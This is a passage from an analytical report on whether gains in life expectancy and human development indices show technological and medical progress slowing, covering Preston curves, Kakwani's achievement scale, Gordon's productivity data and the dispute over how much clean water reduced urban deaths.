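Working-age adults did especially badly. Nautilus' *U.S. Life Expectancy is Circling the Drain* (2026) describes a study in which Steven Woolf of Virginia Commonwealth University found that the death rate of Americans aged 25 to 44 rose by more than 70% between 2010 and 2021. The main causes included drug overdoses, alcoholic liver disease and diseases linked to high blood pressure. Because 2021 was the worst year of the pandemic, the increase overstates the underlying trend, but the United States had been falling behind other countries for decades. In 1980,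 13 countries with more than a million people had a higher life expectancy than the United States. By 2023 it ranked 38th.

The latest figures are much better. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports from provisional data that the age-adjusted death rate fell by 4.6% in 2025, to 689.2 per 100,000 people, and that it fell in every age group. It was the lowest rate in more than a century of records. *U.S. Life Expectancy Reaches New Record High in 2025* (Hayden, 2026) names the continued fall in overdose deaths as a key reason. By the rule of thumb above, a 4.6% fall would add about half a year to life expectancy, taking it to around 79.5.

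Most of the recent fall in the US death rate is recovery from the pandemic. The rate was 715.2 in 2019 and peaked at 879.7 in 2021. It has since fallen by 190 points, but about 164 of those only brought it back to the 2019 level. The remaining 26 points are an improvement of 3.6% over six years, or 0.6% a year, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2000 and 2010. Even some of that improvement may be temporary, because the pandemic killed many frail people who would otherwise have died in the following years. Part of it also comes from reversing an overdose epidemic that other rich countries mostly avoided. The record low death rate is therefore weak evidence that medical progress has sped up.

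### A biological limit, used-up gains or social causes?

These three explanations have different implications for technology. If ageing sets a limit, existing kinds of medicine will add less and less to life expectancy, however quickly they improve. If the easy gains among the young are used up, medicine could be advancing as fast as ever while life expectancy rises more slowly. If the cause is drug use, diet or poverty, we can infer little about technology from the slowdown.

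The best-established explanation is that gains among the young are running out, which accounts for most of the slowdown between generations. But it can't explain the trends in Europe after 2011 or the United States after 2014, where the problem was among adults.

In Western Europe, progress did not slow first among the oldest people or in the longest-lived populations, as it should if a biological limit were the cause. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the yearly decline in the risk of dying between ages 55 and 74 slowed from 2.1% to 0.7% for women and from 2.0% to 1.2% for men. Between 75 and 84, the rate of decline barely changed for women and increased slightly for men. In Steel and colleagues' figures, the six populations with the highest life expectancy in 2011 went on to gain about 1.6 years a decade, compared with about 1.2 for the six with the lowest.

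Another way to look for a limit is to examine how deaths are spread across ages. If people were running into a wall, deaths would pile up in front of it in a narrower and narrower band. Olshansky and his colleagues did find deaths concentrating in a shorter span of years. Ashwin and Scott (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Later Life Mortality Trends and Implications for Longevity*, reached a different conclusion by fitting this formula for the death rate at age a:

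b·e^(−b(a + B)) + c·e^(c(a − C)) + d

The first term describes deaths in infancy, and d is a risk that is the same at every age. The middle term describes deaths in later life, where C is the most common age at death and c measures how steeply the risk rises with age. If lifespans were approaching a fixed limit, c would rise while C stalled. In the countries with the highest female life expectancy, c rose in the first half of the twentieth century but has changed little since, while C has kept rising. Deaths in old age have therefore mostly moved to later ages rather than becoming concentrated near a limit. The increase in C explains 86% of the gain in best-practice life expectancy since 1960.

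Ashwin and Scott found no sign of an approaching limit, although they too project slower gains in life expectancy. A limit might still exist at ages that few people have reached, but it doesn't seem to have caused the slowdown in progress in the 2010s.

*The slowing pace of life expectancy gains since 1950* (Cardona and Bishai, 2018) addresses the same issue by comparing countries with similar life expectancy. It divides 139 countries into four groups by their level at the start of each decade, and finds that gains had shrunk since 1950 in all four. Countries that started below 51 years were far below any biological limit, so something else must have slowed their gains. The comparison is less reliable for the top group, countries that started at 71 or more. Their typical gain in the 1950s is given as 4.8 years, but very few countries can have been in that group, because the highest life expectancy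 in the world in 1950 was Norway's 72.3.

Social causes fit the recent slowdown best. They can explain why it was worst among people of working age and those in the first years of retirement, and why England and Norway diverged although their doctors have access to much the same treatments. Bonnet and colleagues attribute rising deaths among older women in western Germany partly to the fact that these women took up smoking later than women elsewhere. But social causes explain the slower rise in women's record life expectancy less convincingly, because Japan has held the record throughout and has avoided most of America's troubles with drugs and obesity. In Japan, death rates among the old are falling steadily, but perhaps too slowly to replace the gains that once came from fewer deaths among the young.

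### Gordon's one-off century

The economist Robert Gordon makes a similar argument about used-up gains across the whole economy. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calls the years from 1870 to 1970 a special century because so many of its advances could not be repeated. A city can replace wells and privies with running water and sewers only once. Travel sped up from the horse to the jet airliner and then stopped getting faster. Electric light, cars, household appliances and the control of infectious disease transformed almost every part of daily life. In Gordon's view, progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and computing.

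His main statistical evidence is the growth of American total factor productivity (TFP):

| Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.46% |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

Gordon thinks the faster growth of 1994–2004 was the main benefit of computers and the internet, and points out that it lasted only a decade. He expected output per hour to grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, compared with 2.8% between 1920 and 1970. He attributes this only partly to slower innovation. He also thinks that schooling has stopped adding much to productivity, and that inequality, an ageing population and government debt will hold back most people's incomes.

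American women's life expectancy fits his account fairly well, since it rose far more in the first half of the twentieth century than in the second. But part of that difference comes from the United States catching up with the leading countries and then falling behind them. Growth in the women's record also slowed, but by much less.

The oddest feature of Gordon's table is how slow growth was before 1920, in the middle of his special century. Edison demonstrated a practical electric light in 1879, yet productivity surged only some forty years later. Gordon's explanation is that factories and homes took decades to reorganise around electricity and the engine. This is persuasive, but critics can use the same delay against him. If great inventions take forty years to affect the statistics, we can infer little from weak growth in 2014 about technologies that were new in 2000. Gordon's best answer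 is that computers had been in commercial use since the 1950s, so more than forty years had already passed by 2014.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, Gordon's colleague at Northwestern University, objects that nobody can predict future inventions by listing past ones. He expects better scientific instruments and computers to speed up discovery, as telescopes and microscopes once did. Like Mair's reply to Olshansky, this argument shows that the slowdown need not continue, but it isn't evidence against the slowdown so far.

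Other critics think the slowdown is partly an illusion, because official statistics miss the value of free services such as internet search. In 2017, the economist Chad Syverson calculated that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004. He found that estimates of the missing value were far smaller than that. Gordon adds that the statistics missed even more in the past, because they counted almost none of the value of the fall in child deaths.

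Gordon's slowdown also shows up in absolute gains, which Philippon prefers to percentages. If TFP is set to 1 in 1920, at Gordon's growth rates it reaches 2.55 in 1970 and about 3.37 in 2014. It rose by 0.31 a decade in the first period and by 0.19 in the second, so the gain per decade shrank by about 40%. Philippon finds steady gains partly because his comparison starts in 1947, after some of the fastest growth, and partly because his main series counts the effect of better schooling as TFP, while Gordon's excludes it.

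## How the choice of scale changes the answer

Gordon's figures show that American productivity growth slowed in both percentage and absolute terms. For life expectancy, changing the scale can reverse the conclusion. The table shows four measures of the rise in the highest national life expectancy for women, averaged by decade from Shkolnikov and colleagues' data. The last two columns use an assumed upper limit and show the share of the remaining gap closed per decade.

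| Period | Start and end (years) | Years gained per decade | Growth per decade | Share of the gap to 85 closed per decade | Share of the gap to 100 closed per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870s–1900s | 51.2 to 57.4 | 2.1 | 3.9% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| 1900s–1930s | 57.4 to 68.5 | 3.7 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 9.6% |
| 1930s–1960s | 68.5 to 76.4 | 2.6 | 3.7% | 19.5% | 9.2% |
| 1960s–1990s | 76.4 to 83.0 | 2.2 | 2.8% | 38.5% | 10.4% |

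Between the second period and the last, the rate of progress fell by 40% when measured in years and by more than half when measured in percentages. It hardly changed when measured against a limit of 100 years, and more than doubled against a limit of 85. All four columns describe the same women, so anyone who prefers one needs a reason to think it tracks technology better than the others.

### From death rates to life expectancy

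Medicine raises life expectancy by lowering death rates, so death rates may provide a better scale. As a rule of thumb, a 10% fall in adult death rates adds about a year of life expectancy. This follows from a simple formula in which the adult death rate at age x is a·exp(b·x), with b = 0.1, so the rate doubles about every seven years of age.

Suppose a new treatment cuts all adult death rates by a share k. The new rate at age x is (1 − k)·a·exp(b·x), which equals a·exp(b·(x − s)) when

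s = ln(1/(1 − k)) / b

Everyone now faces the death rate that people s years younger faced before. With b = 0.1 and a cut of 2%, s is 0.2 years. If 5% of 80-year-olds used to die each year, 4.9% do now, which used to be the rate at about 79 years and 10 months. Where nearly everyone survives to old age, life expectancy rises by about 0.2 years.

A further 2% cut the next year adds another 0.2 years. After ten years of such cuts, death rates are 18% lower and life expectancy is about 2 years higher. After fifty years, death rates are 64% lower and life expectancy is about 10 years higher. Life expectancy therefore rises in a straight line when death rates fall by the same percentage each year, so a straight line doesn't mean that progress against death is slowing.

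The formula works much less well for deaths in infancy. When these fall at a constant percentage rate, life expectancy rises by less and less and then levels off. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 newborns die almost at once and the others live to 55 on average, so that life expectancy is 44. Halving infant deaths adds 5.5 years, halving them again adds 2.75, and a third halving adds only 1.4. In a rich country where 4 in 1,000 infants die and the rest live to 84, another halving adds about two months.

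If death rates fell by the same percentage every year at all ages, life expectancy would rise quickly at first, as more infants survived, and then more slowly at a steady rate. The women's record has roughly that shape after 1900. Its rate of increase could therefore have fallen from 3.7 years a decade to 2.2 without any slowdown in medicine.

The formula also overstates the effect of progress against old age in places where few people get old. In the invented country at the start of this report, only 351 of every 1,000 newborns reached 60, so delaying all deaths after 60 by a year would add only about a third of a year to life expectancy. The result also depends on b. With b = 0.12 instead of 0.1, a 2% annual fall in death rates adds 1.7 years a decade. If death rates fall faster among the middle-aged than among the very old, b rises and life expectancy no longer follows a straight line.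 Ashwin and Scott found that b has changed little in the leading countries since the mid-twentieth century, so the approximation works better for recent decades than for earlier ones.

Measured by death rates in old age, progress has accelerated. With b = 0.1, the gains in remaining life expectancy for 65-year-old women in the record-holding countries imply that death rates after 65 fell by about 0.6% a year from 1870 to 1950 and about 1.6% a year from 1950 to 2008. The risk of death for 85-year-old Swedish women had barely fallen before 1950, but fell by about 1.3% a year from 1950 to 2018.

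This is the best evidence of acceleration in the life expectancy record, because it requires no assumption about an upper limit. But it covers only old age, and progress against deaths among the young was fastest before 1950. Whether medical progress as a whole sped up depends on how much weight each age group gets.

### Should later gains count for more?

Several economists have argued that a year added to a long average life should count for more than a year added to a short one. In *World Human Development*, the economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura quotes Amartya Sen's 1981 remark that as longevity becomes high, "it becomes more of an achievement to raise it further". Nanak Kakwani argued in 1993 that each improvement should require much greater resources when the standard of living is already high.

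Partha Dasgupta wrote in 1990 that extra years may have less and less ethical worth once life expectancy passes 65 or 70. But he thought later gains deserve more credit in judging a country's performance, because they are harder to achieve. A government deciding where to spend money might reasonably care more about the ethical worth of the extra years, but someone measuring technology should care about how hard they were to achieve.

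Difficulty is a sensible thing to measure, but these arguments assume that it rises and don't estimate by how much. The formula above suggests one reason to doubt that assumption, because each extra year takes the same percentage cut in adult death rates as long as b stays the same. The next cut might take far more research than the last, or it might not. Counting later years for more on the scale assumes, before any evidence, that they are harder to gain.

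Life expectancy gives heavy weight to preventing early deaths, which Angus Deaton called arbitrary in 2006. That criticism seems too strong when life expectancy is used to measure human benefit, since the weight follows directly from counting every year of life equally. It is much more convincing when the goal is to measure technological progress. A vaccine for infants and a drug for heart disease may represent equally large advances in knowledge, but the vaccine can add many times as much to life expectancy.

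Giving extra credit to later gains corrects for this only indirectly, because such a scale uses the average length of life, regardless of the ages of the people saved. A country with a life expectancy of 75 gets the same credit for gaining a year by preventing road deaths among teenagers as by treating strokes. Comparing death rates at each age addresses Deaton's objection directly.

Prados de la Escosura adds that longer lives tend to be healthier and longer schooling tends to be better, so a year gained later should count for more. For health, he relies on estimates for 1990 to 2016 in which the share of life spent with disability fell. Hay and colleagues' newer estimates show the share spent in poor health rising since 1990, so health is a weak reason for giving the latest gains extra credit.

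### Kakwani's scale and its upper limit

Kakwani (1993), in *Performance in Living Standards*, derived an achievement scale from a set of formal conditions. One of them is that a given increase must count for more when it starts from a higher level. If x is life expectancy, M the upper limit and M₀ the lower one, the formula is

I = [ln(M − M₀) − ln(M − x)] / ln(M − M₀)

Two gains are equal on Kakwani's scale if they close the same share of the remaining distance to M. The scale therefore ranks the four periods in the same order as the last two columns of the table at the start of this section.

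With limits of 20 and 85 years, raising life expectancy from 30 to 40 shrinks the distance to the upper limit from 55 years to 45, and raising it from 70 to 80 shrinks that distance from 15 to 5. The second gain counts ln(15/5) / ln(55/45), or about 5.5, times as much as the first. The lower limit cancels out of this comparison, but the result depends heavily on the upper limit.

| Assumed upper limit (years) | How many times as much 70 to 80 counts as 30 to 40 |
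|---|---|
| 81 | 11.0 |
| 85 | 5.5 |
| 90 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 2.6 |
| 120 | 1.9 |

The ratio grows without bound as the assumed limit approaches 80, and it falls toward 1, the same result as counting in years, as the limit moves further away. The choice of limit therefore largely determines whether progress near the top looks fast. Recent gains look extraordinary if the limit is 85 and fairly ordinary if it is 120. The scale can't show that technology is accelerating, because the limit can't be determined from data on past life expectancy.

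Kakwani's formula belongs to a family with a second adjustable number, ε, which sets how much more weight the scale gives to later gains. At ε = 0, every year counts the same. At ε = 0.5, with a limit of 85, the step from 70 to 80 counts 2.3 times as much as the step from 30 to 40. Kakwani chose ε = 1, which gives the logarithmic formula, because lower values failed some of his conditions for measuring improvement, but this is a good reason only if one accepts those conditions.

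The formula also gives odd results near the upper limit. It reaches 1 one year below the limit, where M − x = 1, and not at the limit, as Prados de la Escosura describes. It goes to infinity at the limit and is undefined above it. This is already a practical problem, since UNDP reports that life expectancy has passed 85 in Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino, and Japanese women had also passed it by 2017.

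UNDP calls a life expectancy of 85 "a realistic aspirational target", which is a much weaker claim than calling it a biological limit. UNDP used 85 until 2009, then switched to 83.2, the highest value observed since 1980, and returned to 85 in 2014. When it compares the sexes, it uses 87.5 for women and 82.5 for men. With a limit of 83.2, a rise in life expectancy from 80 to 81 counts about 70% more than with a limit of 85.

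In Prados de la Escosura's first index, which used 83.2, the longevity score for rich countries rose by 0.062 in the 1970s and by 0.113 in the 1990s. Life expectancy rose by about two and a half years in both decades, so the apparent acceleration comes entirely from the scale.

Schooling has even less of a natural ceiling. UNDP sets its upper limit for mean years of schooling at 15, the highest value projected for 2025. Its limit for expected years is 18, which corresponds to a master's degree in most countries. On Kakwani's scale with a limit of 15, the steady rise in the world average since 1950 instead speeds up, from 0.024 points a decade between 1950 and 1975 to 0.031 between 1995 and 2015.

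### Human development since 1870

Prados de la Escosura has used Kakwani's scale to build the longest worldwide indices of human development. The first covers 1870 to 2007 and combines life expectancy, education and income. He measured education by literacy and enrolment, and put education and life expectancy on Kakwani's scale. He took the logarithm of income, so that each extra dollar counts for less as a country gets richer. The index is the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product), so a high score in one area can't fully make up for a very low score in another.

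For comparison, he used similar data to calculate a UN-style index, in which every year of life and every percentage point of literacy or enrolment counts the same. The table gives the growth rates he reports and the gains in index points calculated from his figures.

| Period | Achievement index, growth per year | Achievement index, points per decade | UN-style index, growth per year | UN-style index, points per decade |
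|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.1% | 0.011 | 0.9% | 0.020 |
| 1913–1970 | 1.6% | 0.032 | 1.3% | 0.049 |
| 1970–2007 | 1.1% | 0.041 | 0.7% | 0.045 |

Both indices grew fastest in percentage terms between 1913 and 1970, and Prados de la Escosura treats those years as the great period of progress. In index points, the UN-style index also slowed slightly after 1970, but the achievement index sped up by more than a quarter. Someone who accepts Kakwani's scale must still choose between points and percentages. Percentages favour periods that start from a low level, which partly offsets the extra weight the scale gives to later gains.

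*Augmented human development in the age of globalization* (Prados de la Escosura, 2021) presents a second index, which replaces literacy and enrolment with years of schooling and adds a fourth component, political and civil liberties. This index rose 5.3-fold between 1870 and 2015, or 1.2% a year. With an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean, the rise would have been 3.4-fold. Life expectancy accounts for 37% of the growth and education for 32%. Liberties contributed heavily in the 1950s and in the last two decades of the twentieth century, when communism collapsed in eastern Europe. Liberties matter for human development but reveal little about technology, so the first index is more useful here.

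The 2021 paper also gives world life expectancy on several scales, and the period in which it rose fastest depends on the scale. Of the periods 1913–1950, 1950–1975, 1975–1995 and 1995–2015, the first had the fastest rise in percentage terms, at about 11.5% a decade. Measured in years, the rise was fastest in 1950–1975, at 4.8 years a decade. On Kakwani's scale, it was fastest in 1995–2015, at 0.043 points a decade, compared with 0.039 in 1950–1975. Raising that scale's upper limit from 85 to 100 makes 1950–1975 the fastest again. The choice of dates also matters, because a period starting in 1960 would begin during China's famine and include the recovery from it.

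The acceleration in the early twentieth century appears on every scale. Measured in years, world life expectancy rose about four times as fast between 1913 and 1950 as between 1870 and 1913. The pace also rose sharply in percentages and on Kakwani's scale.

The size of that acceleration is less certain, because many of the early figures are assumptions. In *Augmented Human Development Index*, Prados de la Escosura (2023) set life expectancy at 25 in Asian countries without data before 1929, and in Kenya and Uganda from 1870 to 1929, even though the estimate for the 1930s was 23.9. He gave Libya the same values as Egypt and estimated some African figures from people's heights. Where he assumed 25, measured progress is zero until the data begin, and any earlier improvement appears as a sudden rise afterwards. This probably exaggerates the acceleration but doesn't account for all of it, since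 rich countries with much better records also progressed faster after 1913.

### Human development and economic growth

Economic growth sped up and slowed down at different times from human development. Between 1914 and 1950, two world wars and the collapse of international trade slowed the growth of income per head, yet health and education improved rapidly in most of the world. After 1950, income grew faster than human development. From 1870 to 2015, the second index without its income component grew by 1.4% a year and income per head by 1.6%.

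The closeness of those two averages means little, because income has no upper limit, while the growth rate of the index depends on Kakwani's formula and the limits UNDP sets. The difference in timing is much better evidence, because it also appears in individual countries and in plain death rates. In Jamaica, mortality fell sharply between 1920 and 1965, especially in the late 1920s and 1930s, when income per head was almost flat. India's life expectancy also improved in the first half of the twentieth century while incomes stagnated.

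Gains like these can't simply be movements along the Preston curve, which relates countries' life expectancy to their income per head at one date. They also make it risky to judge the pace of progress from economic growth alone, because the century's worst decades for income fell in the middle of one of the best periods on record for health and schooling.

### The UN index and its latest reading

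The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses a linear scale for life expectancy and schooling in its Human Development Index, not Kakwani's scale. It subtracts the lower limit from a country's figure and divides by the distance between the limits. Raising life expectancy from 30 to 40 therefore adds 0.15 points, the same as raising it from 70 to 80.

UNDP's worked example is Benin in 2023. Life expectancy was 60.8 years, which gives a health score of (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20), or 0.628. Expected schooling of 10.4 years scores 0.578 and mean schooling of 3.2 years scores 0.213, which average to an education score of 0.396. Income per head of $3,806 scores 0.550 on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $75,000. The geometric mean of the health, education and income scores is 0.515.

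The world index rose by just 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). Outside the pandemic years, that is the slowest progress since the index began. UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025) says the previous year's report had already projected the smallest increase since 1990, again leaving out the crisis years. At the current pace, the world will reach a score of 0.8, which UNDP calls very high human development, around 2060 instead of around 2030.

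Switching to Kakwani's scale would reduce this slowdown but probably not remove it. With an upper limit of 85 years, an extra year of life expectancy counts about 1.7 times as much at the 2024 world average as at the 1995 average. If the pace of gains in years fell to a fifth of its earlier level, as the pace of the whole index did, the pace on Kakwani's scale would still fall to about a third.

The slowdown is better evidence about human welfare than about invention. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* cites conflict, food insecurity and an unstable climate as weakening countries' ability to recover, and reports that every developing region is below its pre-2020 path. A war can close schools and clinics without any loss of the knowledge needed to run them. The increase of 0.001 also covers only one year and is the smallest change visible in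 an index published to three decimal places.

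## How much of the gain in life expectancy came from technology

Life expectancy can rise because doctors have better treatments, but also because people eat better, stay at school longer or give up smoking. Anyone who uses life expectancy to judge the pace of technological progress needs to know how much each contributed. Most estimates start from a method that the demographer Samuel Preston published in 1975.

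### Preston's curve

Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per head in the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period, the countries lay roughly along a curve, now called the Preston curve, that rose steeply at low incomes and flattened at high ones. The curve shifted upwards over time, so a country in the 1960s generally had a higher life expectancy than a country with the same income in the 1930s.

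A country's life expectancy can therefore rise because the country gets richer and moves along the curve, or because the whole curve shifts up. The table gives life expectancy on two invented curves.

| Income per head | 1930s curve | 1960s curve |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 40 | 52 |
| $2,000 | 45 | 58 |

Suppose a country's income doubles from $1,000 to $2,000 between the 1930s and the 1960s, and its life expectancy rises from 40 to 58. On the 1930s curve, doubling income adds 5 years, so income explains 5 of the 18 years gained, or 28%. On the 1960s curve, the same doubling adds 6 years, or 33% of the gain. Researchers often average the two answers because neither curve is the right one to use. Here the average attributes 31% of the gain to income and 69% to the shift between the curves.

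Preston estimated that rising incomes explained 10% to 25% of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He attributed the other 75% to 90% to an upward shift of the curve relating life expectancy to income, which means that people lived longer at the same level of income. He thought the shift came mainly from the spread of methods based on the germ theory of disease.

But the shift is a remainder, like total factor productivity. It includes the effects of new vaccines along with those of schooling, sanitation laws, smoking habits and anything else that changes life expectancy at a given income. Movement along the curve also depends partly on technology. People in rich countries live longer partly because their countries can buy drugs and build sewers, and some of those drugs, such as penicillin, weren't available to even the richest countries in 1850.

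The remainder can have several causes, as Swedish data show. *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* draws Preston curves for Sweden alone, using life expectancy at age 40 in twenty income groups. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, the curve rose most among high earners, especially men. Better medicine could explain this, but so could healthier habits among the well-off.

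### Later tests

Prados de la Escosura (2022), in *Health, income, and the Preston curve*, extended the method to 112 countries from 1870 to 2015. He measured life expectancy on Kakwani's achievement scale, which gives gains more weight when life expectancy is already high, and called the remainder "medical knowledge".

| Period | Share due to income | Share due to everything else |
|---|---|---|
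| 1870–1913 | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| 1913–1950 | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| 1950–1970 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 1970–2015 | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| 1870–2015 | 50.2% | 49.8% |

The result for 1913–1950 agrees with the lower end of Preston's range. The result for 1950–1970 is hard to believe, because antibiotics and the insecticide DDT were spreading through poor countries at the time. Prados de la Escosura notes that at high incomes the 1970 curve lies below the 1950 one. In 1950 the countries with such incomes were mostly in Western Europe and North America, where schooling was good. By 1970 they were mostly in southern and eastern Europe and Latin America. So the curve can stay in place while medicine improves, if countries with worse schools move into the higher income range.

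The long-run half-and-half split is also approximate. Weighting the four periods' shares by the size of their gains raises the share of the total explained by income from 50% to about 60%. More than half of the total gain falls after 1970, largely because of the achievement scale.

Other researchers give income a bigger role than Preston did. *The Intimate Link between Income Levels and Life Expectancy* (2016) finds that income per head by itself explains more than 64% of the variation in life expectancy across 197 countries and 213 years. However, income and life expectancy both rose almost everywhere over that period, so they would be closely correlated even if something else had driven both. The study still finds a link after controlling for changes common to all countries, but the 64% figure was calculated without that control.

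The economist Dean Jamison and his colleagues questioned a different assumption, that technical progress reaches every country at the same speed. They studied deaths under the age of five in developing countries and found that the pace of progress varied widely, even after allowing for income and schooling. Countries can mostly use the same inventions, so much of this variation must come from how quickly each country adopts them.

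### Does education explain more than income?

Lutz and Kebede (2018), in *Education and Health*, redrew the Preston curve for 174 countries with mean years of schooling in place of income. The new curve was close to a straight line and hardly shifted between 1970 and 2010. They took this to mean that little was left for medical progress to explain. They suggest that education raises both income and life expectancy, and that the link between income and life expectancy is largely spurious.

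They also estimated how life expectancy changes within a country when schooling or income changes. A coefficient of 1 in the table means that a rise of one standard deviation in the variable goes with a rise of one standard deviation in life expectancy.

| What the model includes | Income | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| One variable at a time | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Both variables | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Both variables and a separate effect for each year | 0.11 | 0.40 |

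In the last row, the effect of income is too small to distinguish from zero, but the coefficient for schooling has also fallen by more than half. The yearly effects capture whatever raised life expectancy in all countries at once, which would include worldwide medical progress. The table therefore supports the claim that schooling matters more than income, but it doesn't show that medicine matters little.

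Prados de la Escosura repeated the test with data from 1870 and found that the schooling curve did shift upwards, especially between 1913 and 1950. Lutz and Kebede also report an exception to their own finding. From 1990 to 2010, child deaths in the countries with the least schooling fell faster than mothers' education would predict, which they credit to international health campaigns.

It is harder to tell whether education causes people to live longer. Surveys in 43 developing countries found that a mother's education predicted her children's survival better than her household's wealth did. A stricter test is to study the effects of laws that force pupils to stay at school for an extra year. Lutz and Kebede dismiss such studies, arguing that learning to read changes how people think but one more compulsory year is unlikely to. They may be right, but without such studies their evidence is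 mostly correlational.

Education and technology can contribute to the same gain in life expectancy. A vaccine, for example, saves more children if parents know why it is needed. Preston saw schooling as one of the main ways medical knowledge spread. In his 1980 follow-up, a literacy rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about two more years of life expectancy, and a 10% higher income with about half a year more.

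### Food, tuberculosis and city life

The other way to measure technology's share is to go through the causes of death one at a time. The physician Thomas McKeown did this for Britain and concluded in 1976 that medical discoveries had contributed little to the fall in deaths in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He attributed most of the fall to better living standards, above all better food. The economic historian Robert Fogel later made a similar case for England and the United States.

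Tuberculosis shows why McKeown's argument was attractive. According to NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, the disease killed 194 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 71 in 1930, before any drug could cure it. Public health campaigns achieved little. In data from more than 500 towns and cities, opening a state sanatorium cut deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs by almost 4%, and requiring doctors to report cases had a modest effect. There was little evidence that other measures, such as bans on spitting, worked.

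However, ruling out drugs and campaigns doesn't show that food was the cause. Housing also improved, and the disease itself may have become less virulent. McKeown's critics, including the historian Simon Szreter, argued that he had overlooked the work of local governments on water, sewers and housing. The fall in deaths was also concentrated in cities, where death rates had been much higher than in the countryside but had dropped to a similar level by the 1940s. Cleaner water and sewers would favour cities in this way, but it isn't obvious that better food alone would.

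### The dispute over clean water

The best-known estimate of clean water's effect on deaths comes from 13 large American cities between 1900 and 1936. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, Cutler and Miller compared death rates before and after each city began to filter or chlorinate its water. They concluded that clean water caused nearly half of the fall in total deaths and three-quarters of the fall in infant deaths. Their *Erratum* lowered these shares to 41% and 59% after the economist Claudia Goldin spotted an arithmetic mistake.

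*Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2018) studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found much smaller effects. Filtration cut typhoid deaths by nearly 40%, as in the earlier study, but infant deaths by only 11% to 13% and total deaths by only 1% to 3%, the last too little to distinguish from zero. Chlorination, sewage treatment and rules for clean milk had no clear effect.

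They then went back to Cutler and Miller's data to find out why. Their summary for the Cato Institute says that 79 of the 410 infant death counts contained copying errors. For Pittsburgh in 1901, for example, the data listed 6,578 infant deaths, but that was the number of deaths at all ages, and only 1,580 infants had died. With the original data, filtration seemed to reduce infant deaths by 35%. Removing observations that depended on a false zero for Memphis lowered this estimate to 31%, correcting the infant death counts lowered it to 12%, and correcting the dates when cities began treating their water lowered it to about 6%.

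Cutler and Miller (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, accept that they made mistakes and that the effect on infants was smaller than they had thought, but they still attribute 38% of the fall in total deaths to filtration. The remaining disagreement is largely about population estimates for the years between censuses. If the estimate is too high after a city starts filtering its water, the calculated death rate is too low and filtration appears more effective than it was. Using Census Bureau estimates throughout halves the effect on total deaths, according to NBER.

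The smaller estimate seems more likely to be right. In Cutler and Miller's breakdown, diseases carried by water account for only about 5 of the 41 percentage points, and pneumonia and tuberculosis for 13. Their estimate could still be right if typhoid left people too weak to survive other infections, but this indirect effect would have to be surprisingly large. Filtration also had no clear effect on small children's deaths from diarrhoea between June and September, when many died of it, though it reduced these deaths by 15% in the rest of the year. This suggests that the summer infections came from food or from other people.

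Sanitation still mattered. By 1900 the fall in city deaths was well under way, and most large American cities already had sewers. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of 60 Massachusetts towns from 1880 to 1920, in which clean water and sewers together explained about a third of the fall in child deaths. In Paris, connecting a neighbourhood to the sewers added several years to its residents' lives.

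### From vaccines to heart drugs

New vaccines began to arrive in the 1890s, followed by sulphonamide drugs in the late 1930s and antibiotics in the following decades. Record life expectancy for women rose by 32 years between the 1870s and the 1990s, and the leading countries had gained 17 of those years by the 1930s. Drugs that cure infections came too late to explain those 17 years, although vaccines and the germ theory may explain some of them.

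Prados de la Escosura attributes more of the gain in poorer countries to cheap prevention than to drugs. Between the 1920s and 1950, most people there could not afford the new medicines, and colonial governments seldom spent much on health. Deaths still fell, partly because people learned how infections spread. The drugs had a clearer effect on deaths in childbirth, which dropped sharply once doctors could treat infections with sulphonamides and penicillin.

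After 1960, the biggest gains in life expectancy in rich countries came from a fall in deaths from heart disease and stroke. The Incidental Economist's *To what extent is health care responsible for our longer lives?* quotes an estimate that medical advances caused as much as two-thirds of the fall in American deaths from these diseases. Most of the rest came from less smoking.

In *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care To US Life Expectancy Changes*, Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020) examined the 3.3-year rise in US life expectancy between 1990 and 2015. For each cause of death, they calculated how much life expectancy would have changed if only the death rate from that cause had changed. They then used published models and expert opinion to divide that effect among public health, drugs and other medical care. The table shows seven of the twelve causes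 they studied.

| Cause of death | Years gained | Public health | Drugs | Other medical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1.76 | 39% | 52% | 7% |
| Lung cancer | 0.34 | 81% | 5% | 11% |
| Stroke | 0.33 | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| Infant deaths | 0.28 | 39% | 21% | 20% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.24 | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Road accidents | 0.19 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Overdose and poisoning | −0.32 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

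Public health accounts for 44% of the gain, drugs for 35% and other medical care for 13%. Unexplained changes, mainly a rise in recorded deaths from dementia, subtract 7%. The remaining 15% comes from causes Buxbaum and colleagues did not study.

The split depends on debatable choices. The study counts opioid deaths, including those from heroin and illegal fentanyl, against the share credited to drugs. If poor regulation is to blame instead, the shares for drugs and public health swap places. The American drug industry's trade association helped fund the study, though the choice about opioids does not favor its members.

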